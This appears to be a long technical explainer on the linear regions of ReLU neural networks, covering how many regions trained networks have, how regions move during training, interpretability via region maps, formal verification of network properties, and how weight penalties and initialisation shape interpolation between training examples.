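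The tent map shows one way doubling can fail. If we change its weights from 2 and −4 to 0.9 and −1.8, the tent peaks at 0.45. One unit in each later copy switches on only when its input exceeds 1/2, so it stays off, and the function has two pieces no matter how many copies we stack.

A unit in a later layer adds a kink wherever its input crosses zero. For the input to cross zero many times, either it must be very steep, so that it swings over a wide range, or the earlier layers and the unit's bias must be carefully coordinated. Random weights of the usual size provide neither, so a typical unit's input crosses zero only a few times along a line, no matter which layer the unit is in.

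Hanin and Rolnick formalize this reasoning by proving that, for random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units. Each layer therefore adds to the count along the line instead of multiplying it, and on average, doubling a network's depth produces no more regions than doubling its width. Goujon and colleagues extend the upper bound to networks with other piecewise linear units, such as maxout.

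For networks with a single input, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, found that the constant of proportionality is one. When the layers are very wide, the expected number of regions on the whole line equals the number of units, up to an error that is small by comparison. A first-layer unit contributes exactly one kink. A unit in a later layer may contribute none or several, but it also contributes one on average. Almost all of these kinks reach the output, because each unit in the next layer passes a kink on with probability 1/2, and the chance that every unit in a wide layer blocks it is negligible.

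With more inputs, the regions fill a volume. Hanin and Rolnick proved in their other 2019 paper, the one that separates activation regions from linear regions, that a network with n inputs and N units has on average at most

(T × N)ⁿ / n!

activation regions per unit of volume, provided that N is at least n and the volume is not too small. The constant T depends on how steeply the units' inputs change and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, though it can affect T. For a standard random start, T stays moderate if the layers are wide compared with their number. With T = 1, the bound is about the number of regions that a single layer of N units would have. The theorem covers networks without shared weights, which leaves out convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for those.

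"Few" regions here means few compared with the maximum. For 784 inputs, 10,000 units and T = 1, the bound is about 10¹²⁰⁵ regions in the cube that contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. That is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰) conceivable activation patterns, but still far too many to list.

### What training does to the count

The theorem would also apply to trained weights if T stayed moderate, but no one has proved that it does. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions while training networks on MNIST. They counted within planes through the origin and two random training images, because the expected count in two dimensions is only about N²/2, or about 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 units. The counts started near the predicted number. During 20 passes through the data they dipped slightly and then recovered, and they never grew exponentially.

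Recognizing digits may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick gave networks tasks in which more regions would help. They replaced some MNIST labels with random ones and trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorize them. Along lines through the input space, the region count stayed close to 96, the number of units, and rose only slightly as the share of random labels increased. They also trained the same design to memorize random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. The expected count was 96²/2 = 4,608. Memorizing more points produced more regions, but never more than a small multiple of the starting number, and the network failed to learn the hardest version of the task. Changing the learning rate or the size of the initial weights did not alter this.

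In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) counted the regions in networks trained on an ordinary curve-fitting task. The networks had two inputs and five layers of 25 units, and learned a smooth surface with several hills and valleys. The rule N²/2 predicts about 7,800 regions for this design. Within the square of inputs used for training, the networks had 6,717 on average, or 8,560 with a penalty on large weights. The folding construction shows that weights chosen to maximize the number of regions would give this design at least 12¹⁰, about 62 billion.

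Training may change the number of regions more near the training data. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) studied larger convolutional networks trained on small color photographs. They followed short closed paths that connect a training image with slightly shifted copies of itself. Depending on the training setup, 79% to 100% of these paths crossed more regions after training than before. This is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's finding because their planes mostly pass through inputs that look nothing like digits.

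A difficult enough task can even reduce the count. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, again used two inputs and three layers of 32 units, and assigned random labels to random points. They counted every region that met the square containing the points. Before training there were about 1,151. After 10,000 passes through the data, the average over five runs depended on the number of points:

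| Points with random labels | Regions after training |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 68 |

Up to 500 points, the number of regions rose as the network had more to memorize. Beyond that the count fell, and with 10,000 points the network failed to form a useful boundary between the two labels. The network has a little over 2,200 weights and biases, so 10,000 random labels are probably more than it can store. With 5,000 points, a different optimizer left 962 regions instead of 452, still fewer than at the start. These are small networks on an artificial task, and real labels have patterns a network can use. But the result rules out the simple idea that training creates as many regions as the task requires.

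Qi and colleagues also measured the gap between the functions a network can express and those it learns in training. They prove that along a line, a ReLU network has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) pieces, where the n's are the widths of its hidden layers. By this bound, a network with three hidden layers needs at least 5 units to compute a function with 16 pieces. When they trained networks to fit such functions to within 0.02, the smallest that succeeded had 144 units. No network succeeded for functions with 24 or 32 pieces, even the largest, which had 192 units.

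### Counting is hard, and many regions are nearly alike

Most of these experiments use two inputs, or lines and planes through a larger space, because counting all the regions of a realistic network is infeasible. The formula for one hidden layer applies only in general position. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that for arbitrary weights, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. With two or more hidden layers, the paper shows that even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard, so no efficient method can decide it in every case if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. Under similar assumptions, no efficient method can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

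The number of regions also depends on the definition of a region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature. One of their example networks, with six hidden units, has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition.

Even an exact count of regions is a poor measure of how much a function bends, because neighboring regions can have almost the same affine map. Gamba and colleagues measured bending directly, as the area between the network's actual output along a short segment of inputs and a straight line joining the outputs at its two ends. Over many paths, the correlation between this area and the number of regions ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. When they trained on random labels, which force a function to bend more, one type of network had more regions than with correct labels and the other had fewer.

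They then trained wider and wider versions of one network on photographs, some with wrong labels. The number of regions kept growing with width. The bending grew only until the network was just large enough to fit every label, then shrank, and the error on new images fell with it. Networks with far more weights than examples had more regions but generalized better, because the maps in neighboring regions became more alike.

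Plate and colleagues trained a second network, with a fifth fewer units, to copy the outputs of their first. The copy had about a third fewer regions (4,321 instead of 6,717) and fitted the surface almost as well.

### What a count says about goals and generalization

The number of linear regions limits how finely a function can bend, but it has little to do with whether the function serves a goal. The maximum of ten numbers has only ten linear regions, one for each number that could be the largest, yet computing it is the central step in choosing the best of ten options. Applying the tent map twenty times in a row gives a function with about a million linear regions, but that function only folds an interval repeatedly.

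A count could support the narrower objection that a particular planner's output would have to bend more often along some line than the network's output can. For ten layers of 1,000 units, Qi and colleagues' bound allows about 10³⁰ pieces along a line, so it would rule out very little. The typical count is far lower, roughly 10,000, but it describes what training usually produces rather than the most a network can have, and the objector would still have to show that planning needs more than about 10,000 bends.

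The counts are more relevant to the idea that a network is a table with one formula per region. Suppose the ten layers of 1,000 units classify MNIST images into ten digits. The network then has about 9.8 million weights and biases. A table with one row for each possible image would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ rows. One with a row for each region could be much shorter, but if the region count is near the bound for T = 1, it would still need about 10¹²⁰⁵ rows of 7,850 numbers each. These weights and biases determine every row, so the rows can't vary independently.

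This dependence is already visible in a network with two inputs, one layer of 20 units and one output. It has 81 weights and biases, while the formulas for its 211 regions have three numbers each, or 633 in all. Each unit switches on or off along a line, and changing its output weight changes the formula in every region on the side where it is on. The slope changes by the same amount wherever one crosses that line. In the stacked tent map, moving the first layer's fold shifts boundaries all along the interval. A network with one input and one hidden layer is an exception and does resemble a table, because suitable weights can give each piece any slope.

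If the table's rows were independent, a network could not generalize from its training data. The 60,000 MNIST training images lie in at most 60,000 regions, so they would leave the formulas in all other regions undetermined. Networks recognize new digits because adjusting the weights for one image also changes the formulas in regions that contain no training image. Gamba and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to building the table, in which Trimmel and colleagues (2021) compressed a trained network by keeping only the regions that contained training data. The compressed network recovered only part of the original's performance.

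## How the regions are arranged, and what can be proved from them

The weights that tie the regions' formulas together also determine where the regions lie and which ones touch. Training rearranges the regions, and some researchers think that one late rearrangement explains why networks generalize. The arrangement also lets an analyst write down exactly what the network computes inside a region, and a solver can sometimes use it to prove a fact about every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

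### A layer as a list of maxima

Fitting a curve with straight pieces requires choosing the slope of each piece and the points where the pieces meet. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) explains that choosing the meeting points is a hard combinatorial problem even with one input, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to two inputs.

Networks get around this problem, and Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, explained how. They wrote each output of a layer as a maximum of affine functions,

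s(x) = max(a₁·x + b₁, …, a_R·x + b_R),

which they call a max-affine spline. For a ReLU unit, R is 2 and one of the two functions is zero, since the unit computes max(0, w·x + b). For max pooling over a patch of four numbers, R is 4. Nobody has to specify the regions separately, because region r is simply the set of inputs where the r-th function is the largest. The function max(0, x − 1) has its kink at 1, and changing the offset to −2 moves the kink to 2. Gradient descent therefore moves the boundaries whenever it adjusts the weights.

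A maximum of affine functions is convex, so its graph can have valleys but no peaks. The tent map has a peak at 1/2, which comes from its negative weight, −4. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a ReLU network is a single max-affine spline if no weight after the first layer is negative. Ordinary networks have negative weights and compute a composition of max-affine splines, which can have both peaks and valleys.

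Under the same description, a layer is a kind of quantizer, as *From Hard to Soft* (2018) points out. In signal processing, vector quantization replaces a signal with the label of the cell it falls in. A network's activation pattern is such a label, and Balestriero and Baraniuk measure the distance between two images by how much their labels differ. They also interpret each row of the matrix V as a template for one class, which the network compares with the image by taking their inner product. When they added a penalty that pushed the templates for different classes toward being perpendicular, classifiers of small color photographs became more accurate.

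### How later layers bend the boundaries

The boundary of a later unit is a bent hyperplane, with its bends where it crosses the boundaries of earlier layers. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a second-layer unit is on when

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1

is positive. Where x and y are both positive, the unit's boundary is the diagonal line x + y = 1. Where only x is positive, ReLU(y) is zero and the boundary is the vertical line x = 1. Where only y is positive, it is the horizontal line y = 1. The complete boundary runs up the vertical line to (1, 0), follows the diagonal to (0, 1) and leaves to the left. It cuts three of the four quadrants, so the network has seven activation regions.

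A bent boundary can close on itself. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network with two inputs whose three first-layer units make seven regions. The boundary of a single second-layer unit forms a ring of six segments around the middle region and cuts each of the six outer regions in two, giving 13 regions in total.

In a classifier with two classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the final score is zero, so it is one more bent hyperplane. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that computes the regions and the decision boundary exactly within a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The program found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 units with random weights. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 regions took about seven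 minutes. The program can also produce images that lie exactly on a decision boundary. For one digit classifier, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were plainly 3s, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

When an input crosses the boundary of one unit, a single entry in one of the D matrices switches between 0 and 1, which changes the matrix V by the product of one column and one row. The row describes how the unit's input depends on x, and the column describes how the outputs depend on the unit. Moving along the boundary keeps the unit's input at zero, so only movement across the boundary affects the outputs differently on the two sides.

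### How many neighbors a region has

Gaines and Bi proved that with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbors (regions that share a face with it) on average, however wide or deep the network is, except for special weights that have probability zero. A grid cell has the same number of neighbors, four for a square on graph paper and six for a cube in a stack. For example, twenty lines in general position divide the plane into 211 regions. The other 19 lines cut each line into 20 pieces, and each of the 400 pieces borders two regions, so the average number of neighbors is 800/211, or about 3.79, just under the bound of 4.

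They also gave an upper limit on how many boundaries one must cross to get from any region to any other. For a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m units, the limit is (m + 1) to the power ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. Trained networks stayed far below it. Networks with four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units had about 624,000 regions on average, with 7.85 neighbors each. The limit for these networks is 83,521 crossings, but the two regions farthest apart were about 76 crossings apart.

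Regions that contained training data had more neighbors than average, and Gaines and Bi do not yet understand why. In the final layers of two image classifiers, these regions extended to infinity more often than other regions. In a network that predicted house prices, they did so less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs most of its boundaries between the classes, to separate them, whereas a network that predicts prices needs them around the data points.

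### How regions move during training

Boundaries gather between the classes if training continues long enough. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked this with a measure they call local complexity. They chose 25 random perpendicular directions around an image and took two points along each, one on either side of the image at a small distance (usually 0.005). They then followed these 50 points from layer to layer and counted the units that were on at some of them and off at others. Averaged over many images, this count estimates the density of boundaries near the data without using the labels or the loss.

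One of their networks, with four layers of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Local complexity fell at first, rose while the network learned to fit the images, and began to fall again after about 10,000 steps. During this last phase, which the paper calls region migration, boundaries moved away from both training and test images and collected along the decision boundary. Balestriero and colleagues compare two pictures of a slice through three training digits, one from when the network had just fitted the training data and one from after about 37 times as much training. The later picture has half as many regions, nearly all of them along the decision boundary, and the network's output changes much more slowly around the training images.

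Most practitioners would stop training at the stage shown in the first picture, so networks trained for an ordinary length of time may never reach the migration phase. This helps explain why Gamba and colleagues found more regions near training images after training than before.

The migration coincided with a late improvement in robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The MNIST network already classified ordinary test images well, and after about 10,000 steps it began to classify adversarial examples correctly too. A larger network, ResNet18, also began to do so after about 10,000 steps of training on small color photographs. After 200,000 steps, ResNet18 was almost as accurate on adversarial examples as on ordinary images.

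Humayun and colleagues connect this migration with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. Researchers first saw grokking in small transformers that learned modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. Multiplying the initial weights by eight can also induce it in a network trained on MNIST. Region migration accompanied the late improvement in both cases.

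### Whether migration causes generalization

Humayun and colleagues claim that grokking occurs because regions move away from the data and leave the function nearly linear there. Their evidence is that the two happen together and that changes to the training setup affect both. In wider and deeper networks, the regions moved away and robustness appeared earlier, while random labels delayed both.

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each unit's input using that input's average and spread over the current batch of examples. Balestriero and colleagues explain that this places boundaries close to the training data. When Humayun and colleagues added it, migration weakened and the late robustness disappeared or came much later. But batch normalization, like extra width or random labels, changes many other things about training, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of the regions. A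 more direct test, which Balestriero and colleagues suggest for future research, would be to add local complexity to the loss and check whether forcing boundaries away from the data improves the network sooner. They also note that nobody knows why migration happens so late.

At least part of a mechanism for robustness is known. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines local complexity as the expected density of boundaries near the data after adding a little random noise to the biases. The paper proves that local complexity limits the network's average steepness over the data. If the output changes slowly around an image, an attacker has to alter the image more to change its label. The paper also proves that small weights limit local complexity, which may explain why it falls late in training, since many training methods gradually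 shrink the weights.

However, the limit on steepness also depends on how much the later layers can amplify a change. This amplification varies during training, so the function may not become flatter when local complexity falls. Patel and Montúfar expect networks with simpler regions to generalize better, but they leave it to future work to bound the error on new inputs.

A 2026 comparison shows how loose the relation between region counts and accuracy can be. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, studied networks that learn without labels, for instance by giving two altered versions of the same image similar internal representations. They compared these with networks trained on labels, using MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They counted regions in a slice through three images from different classes.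 These are five of their seven methods:

| Method | Uses labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

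Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that measurements of regions can reliably indicate a network's performance, but in their counts, more regions didn't always mean higher accuracy. On MNIST, the most accurate network had the most regions. On FashionMNIST, the triplet network had about half as many regions as the classifier but was more accurate. MoCo had more regions than SimCLR on both datasets and was less accurate on both. Together, these studies support a correlation between migration and late generalization in certain training runs, but they don't establish that one causes the other.

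### Reading the affine map in a region

When a ReLU classifier labels an image a 7, the matrix V for the image's region gives one kind of exact explanation, because each entry in the row for 7 is the amount by which one pixel raises or lowers the score. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) bases a method of explanation on this fact. The inequalities that define the region show exactly where the explanation applies, and two images in the same region always receive the same explanation.

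But two images are rarely in the same region. The typical counts along a line suggest that a network with 10,000 units has about 10,000 boundaries per unit of length. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single gray level (1/255) would then cross about 39 boundaries. An explanation that is exact for one image would no longer be exact for another that looks identical. It would still be approximately right if the neighboring maps are nearly the same, which they may be, but being exact for the first image does not guarantee this.

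In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) gives up exactness for a more stable explanation. When computing how the score depends on the pixels, Satkiewicz replaces each unit's hard choice between 0 and 1 with a number in between, which is larger when the unit's input is larger. This reduces the contribution of units that are barely on and lets units that are almost on also contribute. On three standard image classifiers, the resulting pixel maps showed recognizable features of the class. Satkiewicz takes this as a sign that the networks approximate a simpler model, though this remains a hypothesis.

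### The polytope lens

Another response is to interpret groups of neighboring regions instead of single ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal parts to work out what algorithm it has learned. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as an activation region. Researchers in that field had first tried to assign a meaning to each unit, but many units respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

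Combinations of units, called directions, often have clearer meanings than single units, but the meaning can change with the direction's strength. Black and colleagues multiplied the internal activity that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer by a constant. The direction stayed the same, but the network's answer changed to cheetah, because the larger values switched units in later layers on or off. They therefore suggested that a meaning belongs to a group of nearby regions that transform their inputs in similar ways, and tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. For GPT-2, whose units are smooth, they recorded only whether each unit's input was above or below zero.

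"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" first predicted that small enough neighborhoods of internal activity would each have a single meaning. Most clusters of internal activity did have one, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA letters. In GPT-2, clusters based only on which units were on or off also made sense. However, most directions found by a standard statistical method had single meanings too, so the result did not favor regions over directions.

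They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, they counted the units that differed between two images and divided that count by the distance between the images' internal activity. Density was higher between classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew toward the output. An untrained network did not show it. This fits with region migration, although the result concerns boundaries in the space of a hidden layer.

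The third prediction, that scaling the internal activity would change the network's answer where it crossed many boundaries, was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activity and zero. Scaling the activity up often changed the answer even though it crossed few boundaries. The regions therefore marked a lower limit on the strength at which a direction keeps its meaning, but not an upper one.

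Black and colleagues say they are "not sure" whether the insight is worth the extra complexity. A complete list of regions and their affine maps fully describes a ReLU network, but so far it has not divided the network into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Someone looking for a goal inside a network needs such parts.

### Proving a property for every input in a set

One can sometimes prove how a network behaves without understanding its parts. For example, the tent map, t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Checking two cases proves this for every x in that range, which testing a thousand values would not. Only the second unit needs cases, because ReLU(x) = x throughout the range. If the second unit is off, then x is at most 1/2 and t(x) = 2x, which is at most 1. If it is on, then x is more than 1/2 and t(x) = 2 − 2x, which is less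 than 1.

The same method works for larger networks. A typical property for a digit classifier is that small changes to a certain image p of a 7 never change its label:

if |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f₇(x) > f_c(x) for every other digit c.

Even if ε is only one gray level, this covers up to 3⁷⁸⁴ digital images, or about 10³⁷⁴. A solver looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the condition but gets another label. Once it fixes which units are on, every condition becomes a linear inequality, and linear programming can efficiently determine whether any input satisfies them all. If no activation pattern allows a counterexample, the property holds for every input in the set. The proof depends only on the weights, so it is equally valid whether or not an input resembles the training data.

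The difficulty is the number of cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and tested it on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. Reluplex starts with the linear conditions and lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if repeated repairs fail. One property it checked was that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value.

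No such shortcut is likely to work for every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, since its activation pattern reduces the problem to linear programming, but a fast method for finding one would also quickly solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check. This is because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle made of conditions such as "a or b or not c". For inputs that are 0 or 1, the network can test this condition by computing 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 exactly when the condition holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 could pass these tests without solving the puzzle, so the network also computes |a − 1/2| for each variable, and the solver must find an input where each of these values is at least 1/2. For inputs from 0 to 1, that leaves only 0 and 1. Finding an input that passes every test is then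 the same as solving the puzzle.

Modern solvers avoid checking most cases by computing bounds. For the tent map, 2 ReLU(x) and 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) each lie between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that t(x) is at most 1. Splitting the second unit into its on and off cases gives bounds of 0 and 1 in each, which is enough. If the bounds show that a unit is always on or always off for the inputs in question, the solver doesn't have to split it.

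We can also prove some bounds without checking every region. The tent map sends every number between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range, so a chain of 20 copies does too. Proving this takes two cases per copy, although the chain has more than a million linear pieces. By contrast, when Gaines and Bi tried to list the regions of a network with only 128 units, they stopped at 8 million.

### How large a network solvers can take on

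Researchers compare their solvers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 30 sets with 3,618 problems in all. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. Two researchers built the second-place tool in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

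The ACAS Xu networks, which are still part of the competition, have about 13,000 parameters. Classifiers for small color photographs had between 2.5 and 3.8 million. The largest network, a version of VGG16, had 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The organizers set 18 problems for it, with a total time limit of six hours. A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool solved all its problems. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as the VGG16 network.

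Solvers can handle more than ReLU networks. The 2026 problems included small vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN can compute bounds for smooth functions and split their input ranges into cases. Piecewise linearity makes the cases simpler because each one is exactly linear.

Rounding complicates the meaning of a proof. Many solvers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, and different software can round differently. An input that only just satisfies a property on one machine may violate it on another. The organizers therefore accepted counterexamples whose outputs missed the required values by up to 0.0001, but did not use them to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

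### What a property can express

A solver needs the property written as a formula about inputs and outputs. Such a formula is easy to write for "no pixel changes by more than ε", but nobody can write one for "the image shows a pedestrian". Many image problems therefore concern small changes to particular photographs, and a proof about those does not apply to a new photograph of another pedestrian. A new version of the competition's language for properties allows formulas that involve several networks or several runs of one network, so an engineer can require, for instance, that an output never falls when a certain input rises.

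"The network has no bad goal" is not a formula of this kind, because a goal concerns effects on the world and the network's outputs are only the first step toward those effects. Engineers who have equations for the rest of the system can add them to the problem. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can prove that a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance for a certain period.

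If someone wrote down the rules of the maze in the example from Hubinger and colleagues, one could also try to prove that the system reaches the door within a hundred moves in every maze of a certain size, whatever the colors of the doors and objects. Such a proof would rule out a detour that kept the system from the door in those mazes, and it would not need to mention a goal. For a system that writes software or gives advice, nobody has a formula for the situations it may meet or for the outcomes that would count as harmful.

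## What a trained network does between its training examples

When nobody can write down the property to prove, the interpolation argument is a reason to study the training data instead. The argument is nearly right for networks with one input and one hidden layer, and mathematicians know which further assumptions it needs there. With hundreds of inputs, it is unclear what "between the examples" means.

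### Small weights and changes of slope

Many trainers use weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. If unit k computes vₖ ReLU(wₖx + bₖ), the penalty is a small multiple of

½ Σₖ (wₖ² + vₖ²).

Trainers commonly leave the biases out of it.

*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) gives a short derivation of how this affects the curve. Doubling w and b and halving v leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). Among all such rescalings, the penalty is smallest when |w| and |v| are equal, and it then equals |w||v|. That product is also the size of the slope change at the unit's kink. For instance, a unit with w = 4 and v = 1 has a penalty of 8.5, while w = 2 and v = 2 gives the same slope change of 4 with a penalty of 4. Keeping the weights small therefore penalizes the total change of slope.

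In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019), Savarese, Evron and colleagues proved that the lowest cost at which a network of any width can compute a function f is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change of slope, which for a piecewise linear function is the sum of the slope changes at its kinks. The second term adds the slopes at the far left and far right. It matters for a function such as f(x) = x, which never changes slope but still has a penalty of 2, because the network has to represent it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This second term disappears if the network has an extra, unpenalized part ax + c.

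Joining the data points with straight lines, and choosing suitable slopes at the two ends, gives the lowest cost of any exact fit, as we would expect from the interpolation argument. However, other exact fits can have the same cost.

### Four points and two curves

Take the points (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1). Two networks with two units each fit them exactly:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 2)

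g(x) = ReLU(1.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 1.5) − 0.5

The first network connects the data points with straight lines and is flat from 1 to 2. The second is a V that continues down to −0.5 at x = 1.5 before it turns upward. Both slopes go from −1 to 1, so both networks have a penalty of 2. They have the same weights and differ only in their biases. Every convex piecewise linear curve between the two that passes through the four points also has a penalty of 2, so the data and the penalty together allow any value from −0.5 to 0 at x = 1.5.

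*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the lowest-penalty fits for any set of points, assuming the ax + c part is unpenalized. The shape of these fits depends on which way the line bends at each data point when neighboring points are joined by straight segments. If it bends in opposite directions at the two ends of a gap, the fitted curve must be straight across the gap. If it bends the same way at both ends, as it does at 1 and 2 in the example, the curve can bend gradually or all at once. Savarese and colleagues saw this freedom in practice when they trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points. Both reached the lowest possible penalty, 4.35, with visibly different curves.

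Including the hidden units' biases in the penalty removes this freedom. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that a kink at position p then adds √(1 + p²) times its change of slope to the penalty. The first curve now has a penalty of √2 + √5, or about 3.65, while the V has a penalty of 2√3.25, or about 3.61, and is the only best fit. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, found the same for classifiers with one input and at least three changes of label. There are in general infinitely many best curves without the biases in the penalty, and exactly one with them. A setting that an engineer might never think about therefore affects the network's output between its training examples.

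The freedom between examples matters less when the examples are closer together. Hanin proved that if m evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1 come from a function whose slope never exceeds L, every fit with the smallest possible total change of slope stays within 2L/m of that function on the interval. With L = 1 and 100 examples, the error is at most 0.02, whichever of these fits training produces. This is the best case for the interpolation argument, and it requires dense data, a limit on how fast the true function changes, and a training method that keeps the total change of slope low.

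### The starting weights also matter

Real training may not find a minimum-norm fit. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes such fits as an idealized view of training by gradient descent. Hanin thinks it plausible, but by no means obvious, that gradient descent reaches one if the penalty gradually vanishes. For classifiers with unpenalized biases, Drabik and colleagues proved that most minimum-norm curves can't be the limit of the best penalized fits as the penalty vanishes.

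Even without any penalty, training favors some curves, and the starting weights influence which ones. Multiplying a unit's input weight and bias by α and dividing its output weight by α doesn't change the function, but it does change how gradient descent then adjusts it. If α is large, the kinks hardly move, and training mostly adjusts how much the slope changes at each of them. The bending is spread over many units, and the function approaches a natural cubic spline, the smooth curve through the data points that minimizes the integral of f″(x)². If α is smaller, the kinks move and gather at the data points, and the function comes close to connecting those points with straight lines. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, and Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, reached this result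 independently.

Sahs and colleagues measured the effect on random data, starting with flat functions whose kinks were evenly spread. With α = 3, the trained networks differed on average by 0.030 from the straight lines joining the data points and by 0.117 from the cubic spline. With α = 100, these differences were 0.159 and 0.030. In the four-point example, the natural cubic spline is −0.15 at x = 1.5, which differs from the earlier answers.

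They also compared a network that started as an ordinary, nearly flat function with one that started as a spiky function. Both ended up fitting the training data almost perfectly, but the one with the spiky start did much worse on new inputs. Gradient descent had removed the spikes only as far as it needed to fit the examples. So ordinary networks behave well between their training examples partly because they start out nearly flat.

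### More data moves the kinks

A curved function leaves a gap between itself and any straight piece. If a line joins two points on the graph of f that are a distance h apart, it misses the graph by at most

h² max|f″| / 8.

A straight line joining two points on x² that are h apart in x differs from the curve by at most h²/4, so halving the spacing cuts the largest error to a quarter. Shifting each line down by half its largest error reduces that error to h²/8, the smallest possible with straight pieces of equal width. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks of eight widths on x² and found errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times that minimum.

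In another experiment, they kept the network at 12 units, which allows at most 12 kinks, and varied the number of evenly spaced examples of x² between −3 and 3. They counted a kink as usable if it changed the slope by more than 0.05.

| Training examples | Usable kinks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 11 |
| 150 | 12 |

Over the same range, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Two extra kinks can't account for most of an almost eightfold improvement, so most of it came from placing the kinks better. The five-example network already had enough pieces to follow the curve well, but five examples were too few to determine where the pieces should go.

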